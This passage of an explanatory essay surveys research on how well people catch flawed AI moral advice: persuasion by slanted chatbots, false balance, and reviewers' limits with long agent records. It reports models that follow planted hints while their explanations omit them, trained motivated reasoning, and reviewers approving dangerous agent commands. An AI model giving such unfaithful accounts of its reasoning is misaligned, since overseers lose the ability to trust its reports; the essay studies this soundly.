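Some of these differences may come from the format of the questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), models' choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Models also don't always favour inaction more than people do. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to divert a runaway trolley in a dilemma where 39.2% of one human sample chose to do nothing. Most of the models in these studies are well behind today's best. The weights may change with each new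 model, but they will probably still be difficult to see in a single answer.

### Whether readers notice

Readers might still sense that advice is lopsided without being able to say which consideration was given the wrong weight. Persuasion experiments give indirect evidence on whether they do, since readers who noticed a skew would presumably try to correct for it.

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge one of two dilemmas. In the first, hitting a switch diverts a trolley from five people towards one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger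 off a bridge. The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because many of them may have already agreed with the advice they read. Participants' estimates of how they would have judged without advice are more informative. These estimates differed depending on which answer participants had read, and in three of four comparisons the gap was no smaller than in the actual judgments. If participants could subtract the advice's influence, the estimates should have been about the same whichever answer they had read.

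Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, because the rest failed to identify their adviser or the advice correctly. The study also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for or against shifted judgments more. Nothing in the answer participants read indicated that ChatGPT had argued the opposite elsewhere, so they weren't necessarily careless.

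*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) came closer to testing whether readers weigh the reasons in front of them. In one of its dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. The self-interested advice praised the market opportunity, suggested uses for the extra $100 and predicted that the uncle would understand. It never mentioned the agreement, but participants had just read about it, so they had enough information to see that the advice gave it no weight.

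In the first study, with 189 people, participants rated the quality of self-interested advice at 39 out of 100 and that of altruistic advice at 79. Those who read the self-interested advice nevertheless gave answers about 13 points closer to self-interest on a 100-point scale. The second study recorded judgments before and after the advice, and confirmed that the self-interested advice shifted them. Participants trusted the AI less when it had earlier given them absurd advice, such as dealing with lazy colleagues through interpretive dance, but they followed its self-interested advice about as much.

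A third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons for selling to the higher bidder. One version gave the reasons above, another gave only a recommendation and restated the problem, and another gave ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The first two versions made participants more inclined to sell to the higher bidder, by similar amounts, while the ridiculous reasons made them less inclined. The comparison is imperfect because the restatement repeated the higher price, which is the main reason to break the agreement. Still, readers seem to have rejected obvious nonsense without examining whether ordinary-looking advice contained a good argument. The bus memo's comparison of minutes would probably pass this kind of check.

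Slanted advice can also reach people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held the assistant's opinion.

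Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether users notice such a slant. The 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Most were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that participants' attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not help.

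If review works in the same way, rejecting a slanted memo would not undo its effect on the reviewer, and a standing notice that AI advice may be biased would offer little protection. But these participants were writing, not looking for faults, and a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, since a suggested argument may be a good one. It is more relevant to review that most of them did not see the slant. Each suggestion was short, so to see it they would have had to notice which side the suggestions kept favouring.

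Readers may also judge fairness partly by whether the advice agrees with them. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science*, published in March 2026, in which participants often called flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when the models just echoed their own views. Conversely, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed the same television news coverage of a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, and each group considered it biased against its own side. Reviewers who judge like this would miss skews in favour of their own preferences and wrongly flag balanced advice as biased. The transport manager, who wanted to close the line from the start, might therefore think that the memo is fair and that a better one is slanted.

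None of these experiments had readers look for skewed weights, so none provides a catch rate. The earlier prediction of 15% to 35% is still a guess, though the studies give little reason to raise it.

### Quoting both sides of a settled question

Most evidence on false balance comes from research on journalism, where reporters often quote one expert from each side. Koehler tested this practice in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less than those who saw only the counts did. They also distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and those on which they did not. In signal detection terms, the first effect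 resembles a change in response bias and the second a loss of sensitivity.

The result is discouraging because the obvious remedy for false balance is to give readers the true proportion. Suppose that 47 of 50 transport researchers agree that shift workers use the night line. A memo that quotes one researcher from each side gives half of its quotations to a view that 6% of the researchers hold. Adding the count may not correct the impression, because the comments swayed Koehler's participants even though they had counts.

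Participants had some reason to give weight to a dissenter's comment, because it may show that the minority has a serious argument. That could justify less confidence in the majority's view, but not a lower estimate of how many experts hold it, which the count had already settled. Koehler did not ask participants whether the presentation was fair, so a reviewer who has the surveys and is looking for false balance may do better than they did, but the manager has only the memo's claim that experts are divided.

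Researchers can detect a lean in a model's writing by collecting many answers to similar requests. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for essays, articles and other texts, which produces about 2.5 million prompts. It distinguishes contested issues, such as AI regulation, where a consistent lean could look partisan, from issues on which a model should take a consistent stance. It also compares models with American voters on 20 issues, and on these every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

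An audit like this can show that a model leans, but someone still has to decide which issues are settled. An average can also hide one-sided answers. If a model wrote confident essays for AI regulation half the time and against it the other half, it would have no overall lean, but every reader would get a one-sided essay. ChatGPT's contradictory advice about sacrificing one person likewise gave each reader only one side.

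### False certainty on open questions

The opposite of false balance is false certainty, or presenting an open moral question as settled. Whether an even-handed answer is a fault therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Answer takes one side | Answer treats both sides as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or argument clearly favours one side | Sound, if it takes the right side | False balance |
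| Informed people remain divided after hearing the arguments | False certainty, if it hides the division | Sound |

The bus memo contains both errors. It presents whether shift workers use the line as an open question, although the surveys settle it. It also treats the open question of whether 67 small gains outweigh one large loss as arithmetic.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two models responded to 1,000 requests each for advice on the trolley problem. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. Most of its other answers avoided a clear yes or no, for example by discussing how complex the choice was. The reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling it 99.2% of the time.

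Two people who each received a clear answer from GPT-4o had about a 49% chance of getting opposite advice, and neither would have known. Nearly all users of o1-mini would have received the same advice, and they might have taken this as a sign that the question has an agreed answer. Krügel and colleagues regard consistency as a basic requirement for a moral adviser. Consistency would have prevented the contradictory advice in their experiment, but it does not prevent false certainty.

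Models also rarely express indecision when they have an explicit way to do so. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the choice between kidney patients but added the option of flipping a coin. People used this option in most scenarios, while the models seldom did. Rewording the option, for example as a need for more information, made little difference for most of the models. Fine-tuning open models on 3,960 human decisions made them choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

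In the same study, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' choices. This gap matters more for organisations that rely on a single model than as a measure of certainty, because one person who answered the same question many times would probably also be consistent. A hundred planners would weigh considerations in a range of ways, while a hundred offices using the same model might all weigh them the same way. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) similarly found that models tended to make more uncompromising choices than people about whom a driverless car should spare.

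A recommendation can be confident without false certainty. The manager asked for advice, and a bare list of considerations would help little. The memo could recommend closure and add that this is right only if a minute lost by a night rider matters less than about three times as much as a minute saved by a daytime rider. Krügel and colleagues would go further and have chatbots decline questions that require a moral stance, or ideally give arguments on both sides with a caveat. Applied to every moral question, this would risk false balance on those with a clear answer.

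Developers' published rules address both errors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to describe significant views fairly, but to explain how much support each has and allocate attention accordingly. It does not require neutrality about violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) calls for balanced information on contested questions, but warns against false balance and tells Claude to be plain where the evidence is clear.

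To follow these rules, a model has to identify correctly which questions are contested. A model that mistook one consultant's doubts for real disagreement among experts could try to apply either set of rules and still produce the false balance in the bus memo.

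## Tests of whether an AI's stated moral reasons are its real ones

A memo can weigh every interest fairly and still give a reason that played no part in its advice. Suppose the manager checks the bus memo's safety argument and finds that drivers did report eleven assaults last year. Assaults are relevant to whether a line should run, and the manager might think eleven are enough to justify closing this one. The argument would pass all these checks and still be a rationalization, because the AI based its advice on the preference in the manager's prompt.

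*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning a language model writes out can be a valid path to an answer without being the computation that led to it. Similarly, a student can copy the answer to a maths problem and then write a valid proof, and a teacher could check every line without learning where the answer came from. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces readers, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A rationalization, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls "post-hoc reasoning", can be plausible but is not faithful.

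### Sound verdicts, unsound verdicts and tailored reasons

A rationalization can support a sound verdict. If the prompt had mentioned that the manager wanted to keep the line, the memo might have recommended keeping it and cited the patients whom night riders care for. That verdict would be sound, but the manager's preference would have produced it, and that preference is not a good ground for it. A reviewer who agreed with the memo would have little reason to look further, even though the same system would advise closing the line if a manager wanted that instead.

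A reviewer has a better chance of catching the error when the verdict is unsound but the grounds are plausible. A manager who thinks closing the line is wrong because of the 90-minute delays may reread the safety argument with some suspicion, though one who already wanted it closed probably won't.

A system can also give users the reasons they want to hear without changing its verdict. It might recommend closure to two managers, citing the budget to one who had complained about overspending and the assaults to one who had complained about crime. Neither manager would see a problem unless they compared memos.

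### The changed-factor test

Rerunning the prompt without the manager's preference is one use of a general test, which has four steps:

1. Choose a factor that should not affect the verdict by the reviewer's own standards, such as the manager's preference.
2. Run the original prompt several times to see how much the verdict varies by chance.
3. Change that factor and nothing else, and run the new prompt equally often.
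4. If the verdicts differ by more than chance, check whether the explanations give the factor as a reason.

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict changes** | A bad reason in plain sight, which the reviewer can reject | Rationalization |
| **Verdict stays the same** | A remark that makes no difference | No sign that the factor matters |

The reviewer can also remove the stated reason from the prompt to test whether it affected the AI's answer. In the bus case, this means running four versions of the prompt, which include the preference, the assault reports, both, or neither. The results might look like these invented ones.

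| The prompt includes | Runs that recommend closure, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Preference and assault reports | 18 |
| Preference only | 17 |
| Assault reports only | 5 |
| Neither | 4 |

The preference adds 13 recommendations to close the line, whether or not the prompt includes the assaults, while the assaults add one. If the first 18 memos all cite safety, nearly all of them cite a reason that made no difference. Twenty runs are enough to show this because the effect of the preference is 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points.

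The reviewer needs all four versions because two factors may each be enough to settle the verdict. If the preference and the assaults each led to closure 18 times out of 20 on its own, removing just one would change nothing, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

The test covers only the factors that someone thinks to change, and it works only if those factors are irrelevant. If the system treated the manager's preference as a sign that the manager knew something about the line, responding to it might be reasonable, though the memo should then mention it. A verdict can also pass the test and still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes whether a verdict stays the same when the answer options are reversed from whether it withstands the user's premises, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

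### Hints that models use without mentioning

Much of the research uses questions with known answers, because a hint that points to a wrong answer is plainly a bad reason to give that answer. Turpin and colleagues established the approach for modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the suggestion.

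In 2025, Anthropic studied whether reasoning models disclose what drives their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not, and they disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that used a hint but wrote that there was none.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging study, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. The study used only one kind of hint, the user's own opinion, on multiple-choice exam questions. The manager's preference is the same kind of hint, but writing a memo about a bus line is a very different task from answering exam questions.

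*Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis that found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5% of thinking traces, compared with 28.6% of final answers. A manager who reads only the final memo could miss an admission in the system's thinking trace. The 87.5% figure may be too high, because a keyword search can count a trace that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the manager's preference might lead the system to look harder for problems with the line, and the assaults it finds might then persuade it to recommend closure. Safety would be part of its real reason for the recommendation, but the manager would still want to know that the search was one-sided.

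Models also rationalize when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of this in leading models of the time, which sometimes changed the facts they stated from one version of a question to another. This kind of rationalization includes a false premise, so a reviewer with the right records could catch it without running the system again.

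### Irrelevant details in moral cases

People can disagree about which factors are irrelevant to a moral question. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used details that few people would call relevant. They placed 30 short stories before moral dilemmas, some pleasant (a picnic), some neutral (getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). In clear-cut dilemmas, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant stories lowered one model's average probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points.

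That model was Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small, and the figure compares an unpleasant story with no story at all. Every kind of story lowered its score. Unpleasant stories lowered the most affected model's score by only a little over 10 points compared with neutral ones, so most of the larger drop seems to come from adding any unrelated text. The effects on GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's behaviour were not statistically significant.

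Instructing models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in the clear-cut dilemmas but did not remove it. In one trace, Qwen3 4B mentioned an untidy roommate from the story as something that might influence the decision, so a reader could at least see the bad reason. Shaw and colleagues did not count how often explanations mentioned the stories, so they measured the stories' influence but not rationalization.

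The second step of the test, measuring chance variation, is important. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 Reddit posts about everyday conflicts and had four models assign blame. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, but chance could explain this because the models gave different verdicts on identical text about 4% to 13% of the time. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, well beyond chance.

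One of their cases comes close to a complete changed-factor test. The narrator had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody at first, but blamed the narrator when the researchers replaced the post's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Their explanations called the narrator paternalistic or judgmental, or cited a failure to respect the girlfriend's autonomy. These criticisms would have applied equally to the original post, and none of the quoted explanations mentioned the new sentence. If the narrator's confidence does make the conduct worse, as some reviewers might think, the explanations should have mentioned it. Across all the posts, this kind of edit raised blame of the narrator by only 1.9 points.

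### Putting the reasons first

A language model generates text in order, so if it gives its verdict before its reasons and has no separate thinking trace, the written reasons can't have produced the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Their sample had more borderline cases than the full set, so the figure for ordinary posts is probably lower.

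Asking a model for its reasons before its answer does not guarantee that the reasons affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* points out that the conclusion may already be implicit early in the process, and the justification may come afterward. But there is also evidence that moral reasoning can change what a model does. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), an October study of two open models, incentives pushed the models to act against their own moral judgments. When they first thought about what was at stake, Llama 3.1 made objectionable choices about 30% as often as it did after an equally long non-moral task, and OLMo-3 about 72% as often. The proportions were almost the same without the incentives, so the reasoning seems to have made the models more careful in general rather than better at resisting pressure specifically.

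### Reasoning towards a trained conclusion

Experimenters can be surer of what causes a model's behaviour when they have trained that cause into it themselves. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In one setting they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In others they rewarded it for always recommending the safer or the riskier of two options, or the earlier or the later of two payoffs. They then gave the trained model written principles that required the opposite.

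As training went on, the model followed the principles less often, and in its reasoning it increasingly misread or played down the ones it broke. In one trace, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry and so help to combat racism. Models trained to prefer either safe or risky options argued for the kind they had been trained to prefer, even when their principles required the opposite.

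Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. A trace can accurately record reasoning that was biased towards one conclusion from the start, so an explanation could pass a faithfulness test and still mislead the manager. Seeing the reasoning can even make review worse, since a small AI monitor sometimes approved answers it had correctly rejected when shown the answers alone.

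The experiment used one small model, ran each setting once and rewarded the unwanted behaviour throughout training. In most settings of the main version, the model also had to give its preferred answer before working through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. A stricter version usually showed the same trend, but less smoothly. The results are good evidence that training can produce motivated reasoning, but weak evidence of how common it is in commercial systems.

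### Reasons made for the reader

Finding tailored reasons requires holding the verdict fixed and checking whether the explanation changes. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) did this with GPT-3 and other models of the period. Each prompt described an action, gave the model a liberal or conservative identity, and stated whether the action was moral or immoral. The model then justified that verdict. According to moral foundations theory, American liberals appeal mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also appeal to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Across 3,000 scenarios, the models' vocabulary shifted in the direction the theory predicts in 49 of 60 comparisons. In the other 11, the differences were all smaller than one percentage point.

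The prompts assigned the model an identity, whereas a real user might reveal their politics in passing. The models are also long out of date. Choosing reasons that an audience cares about is a normal part of honest persuasion, but it becomes a problem when the manager takes the chosen reason to be the system's actual basis for its answer.

A careful reader can sometimes notice that a stated reason doesn't fit the choice. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had AI judges classify more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers reached the two highest stages. But some of the 13 models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices more typical of rule-following or a wish for approval. Such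 a mismatch is weaker evidence than a changed verdict, because people can disagree about which choice a principle requires.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Organisations often test a model by checking whether its verdicts match people's. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) also compared the reasons given for those verdicts. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short moral cases, and for three of the five types of case they also chose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. These models are newer than those in most of the other tests, though no longer the best available.

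Checking only verdicts would have missed several differences between the principles people cited and those the models cited. In commonsense cases, injury and harm made up 41.3% of the principles people cited but 34.7% of those the three leading models cited. The models cited respect more often than people did (25.7%, compared with 18.4%), and honesty and promises less often.

The difference was larger in cases about excuses. In one case, a person asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models classified it as morally wrong. The models seem to have responded to the theft itself rather than to its relevance to the toll.

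However, people also disagree with one another about grounds. The table shows how often two judges chose the same grounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges could choose several principles, so for principles the table shows the number both judges chose divided by the number at least one of them chose.

| Grounds | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in commonsense cases | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
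| Principles in cases about excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reasons in cases about justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A person and a model agree only a little less than two people do, and the middle column includes four weaker open models. The leading models stand out for how much they agree with each other. If one reviewed another's memo, it might accept grounds that a person would question.

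Machidon and colleagues stress that they compared the grounds that models and people stated, not the causes of their verdicts. A model could state a different ground from people and really have relied on it, or state the same ground without having relied on it. Their comparison can't show whether a stated ground produced the verdict, but a changed-factor test could.

### Whether the origin of an argument matters

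Howe and Carroll remark that people also easily convince themselves that a choice is right while unwittingly reasoning towards it, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine than of a colleague. And rejecting an argument because of its origin is a well-known fallacy. If the assaults are real and serious enough to justify closing the line, they justify it whatever led the system to mention them.

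This objection is correct about a single decision in which the reviewer can examine everything relevant. But managers also use reasons to predict what a system will do next. After reading the memo, the manager might let the system handle 40 other lines, expecting it to recommend closing the dangerous ones. In the invented results above, it recommended closure 17 times out of 20 when the prompt included a preference but no assaults. The safety argument was good, but a manager who relied on it to predict the system's other recommendations would have been badly wrong.

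*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds a training method on this idea. The method checks whether a second model, after reading the first model's reasoning, can predict how the answer would change if the prompt changed. In one example, the trained model still followed the user's opinion, but its reasoning disclosed this. It first reasoned towards "yes", then stated that it was deferring to the user and answered "no".

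Where an argument came from also matters when the reviewer can't check everything. A system that looks only for arguments in favour of closure may find several good ones, but the reviewer can't tell from their quality what it passed over. In one respect this is easier to test in a machine than in a person, because a manager can easily rerun a system without a particular preference, whereas a colleague can't forget a preference and advise again.

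### Whether readers can tell

Nobody seems to have measured how often human readers catch a moral rationalization, though such a study may exist under another name. The closest experiment on moral content is *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), in which people checked AI reasoning about 400 scenarios that combined text and images. The researchers planted omissions, contradictions and invented details, and found that a confident tone made people less likely to detect errors but did not reduce their trust. They did not plant rationalizations, which are harder to make because the experimenter has to know what actually caused the AI's verdict.

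Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They removed sentences one at a time and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then tried to pick the sentence whose removal had changed the later one from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

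The reasoning concerned simple maths problems, and some of the correct answers look almost arbitrary. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Missing that is different from missing that a memo matches what its reader wanted. Still, the result fits the earlier prediction that readers can't detect a rationalization when its stated reason is good.

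Clumsy rationalizations are probably easier to detect. In Howe and Carroll's study, one author and an AI judge each rated 50 traces for motivated reasoning on a five-point scale, and their scores were within one point of each other on 46. The author knew what to look for and had the principles that the model was supposed to follow. Their agreement also doesn't prove that either was right, but the traces apparently contained something that both could see.

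A direct test could use memos that all recommend closure and cite the assaults as the reason. Changed-factor tests would already have shown that the assaults drove the advice in half of the memos and that the manager's preference drove it in the other half. Each reader would see one memo, without the prompt, and judge whether its stated reason was the real one. If readers did no better than chance, reading more carefully would not help, and organisations would have to run the changed-factor test themselves.

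## Observations of reviewers facing long reports and agent records

A manager can read the whole bus memo in a few minutes and rerun its prompt twenty times in an afternoon. Neither is practical when an AI system writes a 60-page report or works on a task for hours. Reviewers of such work often read only part of it, so they probably catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in experiments with short drafts.

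Suppose the city asks for a study of its whole night network. Page 3 of the report states that ridership on the line fell by 40%, and page 40 recommends closure because of "low and falling demand". A reviewer who doubts the recommendation finds no figure on page 40 to check, and one who reads page 3 has no reason to think the ridership figure is important. To catch the false premise, a reviewer has to connect the two pages.

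The summary can introduce another error by omitting a harm that the full report describes. According to page 22, 300 night riders would each lose 90 minutes, but the summary gives only a net saving of 53,000 minutes. That figure is accurate because it already subtracts the night riders' loss, but a manager who acts on the summary alone will not learn that anyone loses time. Even a reviewer who has read page 22 may miss the omission, as Fox and colleagues' AI judges often did when a clinical note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

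In an agent record, moral choices often look like technical ones. Suppose the manager asks an agent to run the public consultation on the closure, and the agent takes 200 steps. At step 31, it accepts a default setting that opens the survey only to people with a registered travel card, which excludes riders who pay cash. At step 88, it filters out repeat responses from the same internet address, which discards all but one of the replies that carers sent from their agency's office. At step 140, it drafts a letter to patients' families, finds no mailing list and moves on without sending it. In its closing summary, the agent accurately reports 1,940 valid responses, 71% of them in favour of closure.

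| Kind of error | In a long report | In an agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | One line in an appendix advises hiding the closure | One harmful action sits among routine ones |
| Error of omission | The reviewer has to read everything to be sure that a group is missing | The agent never contacts a group, perhaps without leaving any step to read |
| Skewed weighing | The weights are in the methods chapter and the result is in the summary | A default setting fixes the weights |
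| False factual premise | The figure and the conclusion are many pages apart | An early step returns wrong data that later steps use |
| False balance | Two views get a chapter each, whatever their support | A search or filter determines which surveys the agent finds |
| Rationalization | There are more stated reasons to test, and each rerun costs more | The closing summary gives a reason that had no effect on the agent's choices |

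A long record occasionally helps the reviewer. If it shows that the agent settled on closure at step 12 and first looked for assault reports at step 90, the manager has some evidence that safety was an afterthought, but only if the manager finds both steps and notices their order. A two-page memo would not contain this evidence.

### Three choices among 200 steps

A reviewer who reads a random 10% of the consultation record sees 20 of its 200 steps. The chance that none of the three important steps is among them is

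(180 × 179 × 178) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.73

so the chance of seeing at least one is about 27%. The chance of seeing all three is (20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198), or about 0.1%. Reading more helps, but slowly.

| Steps read | Chance of seeing at least one | Chance of seeing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 58% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 180 | 99.9% | 73% |

Even someone who reads 90% of the record has about a 27% chance of missing at least one of the three. Reviewers can also read a step without recognizing what is wrong with it. At the invented rates used earlier, in which reviewers recognize 40% of the errors they read and act on 90% of those, a 10% sample has about a 10% chance of leading to at least one correction.

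These percentages barely change with the length of the record as long as the reviewer reads the same share of it. In practice, reviewers have a fixed amount of time, so they read a smaller share of a longer record. If the agent took 2,000 steps and the reviewer still read 20, the chance of seeing at least one of three important steps would drop to 3%.

Instead of sampling at random, reviewers could search the record for deleted files, payments and messages to outsiders. This would probably find many errors of commission, but it would miss the travel-card setting and the filter, which look like housekeeping, and a letter that the agent never sent. The volume of material can also force people to rely on other AI systems. The investigators in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) faced more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200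 agents and delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Approving and interrupting agents

Software developers have the most experience supervising agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which describe what it intends to do.

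Neither figure measures how often users catch errors. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users may also reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they want something different. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval requests, so many users have stopped reviewing individual commands.

To measure what users catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have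 cared less about the damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how review changes over a long session. It is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose testers rejected 3% of safe commands at the start, as ordinary users do with commands in general. Their d′ would be about 0.93. If they still rejected 3% of safe commands after 50 requests, d′ would have fallen to 0.24, and they could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected only 0.5% of safe commands by then, d′ would be unchanged, and they would only have become less willing to object.

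The dangerous commands were clear errors of commission. A default setting that excludes cash-paying riders from a survey would probably be harder to notice.

Experienced users let AI agents run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share exceeded 40% by about 750 sessions, and these experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

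That could be a better use of attention than approving every command. It could also partly reflect the change of mode, because someone who no longer gets approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Either way, watching for unusual behavior is better suited to errors that stand out, such as an agent starting to delete records, than to errors that look routine, such as accepting a default setting.

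### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

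The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. On these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

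The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

The lost human review may not have been catching much. The AI systems may have written sound code, or the automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch. If so, the company saved its engineers a good deal of work with little harm.

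The other reading is that the measures can't detect the harm. A high merge rate means little once review becomes more lenient, because lenient reviewers approve more changes. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues point out that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

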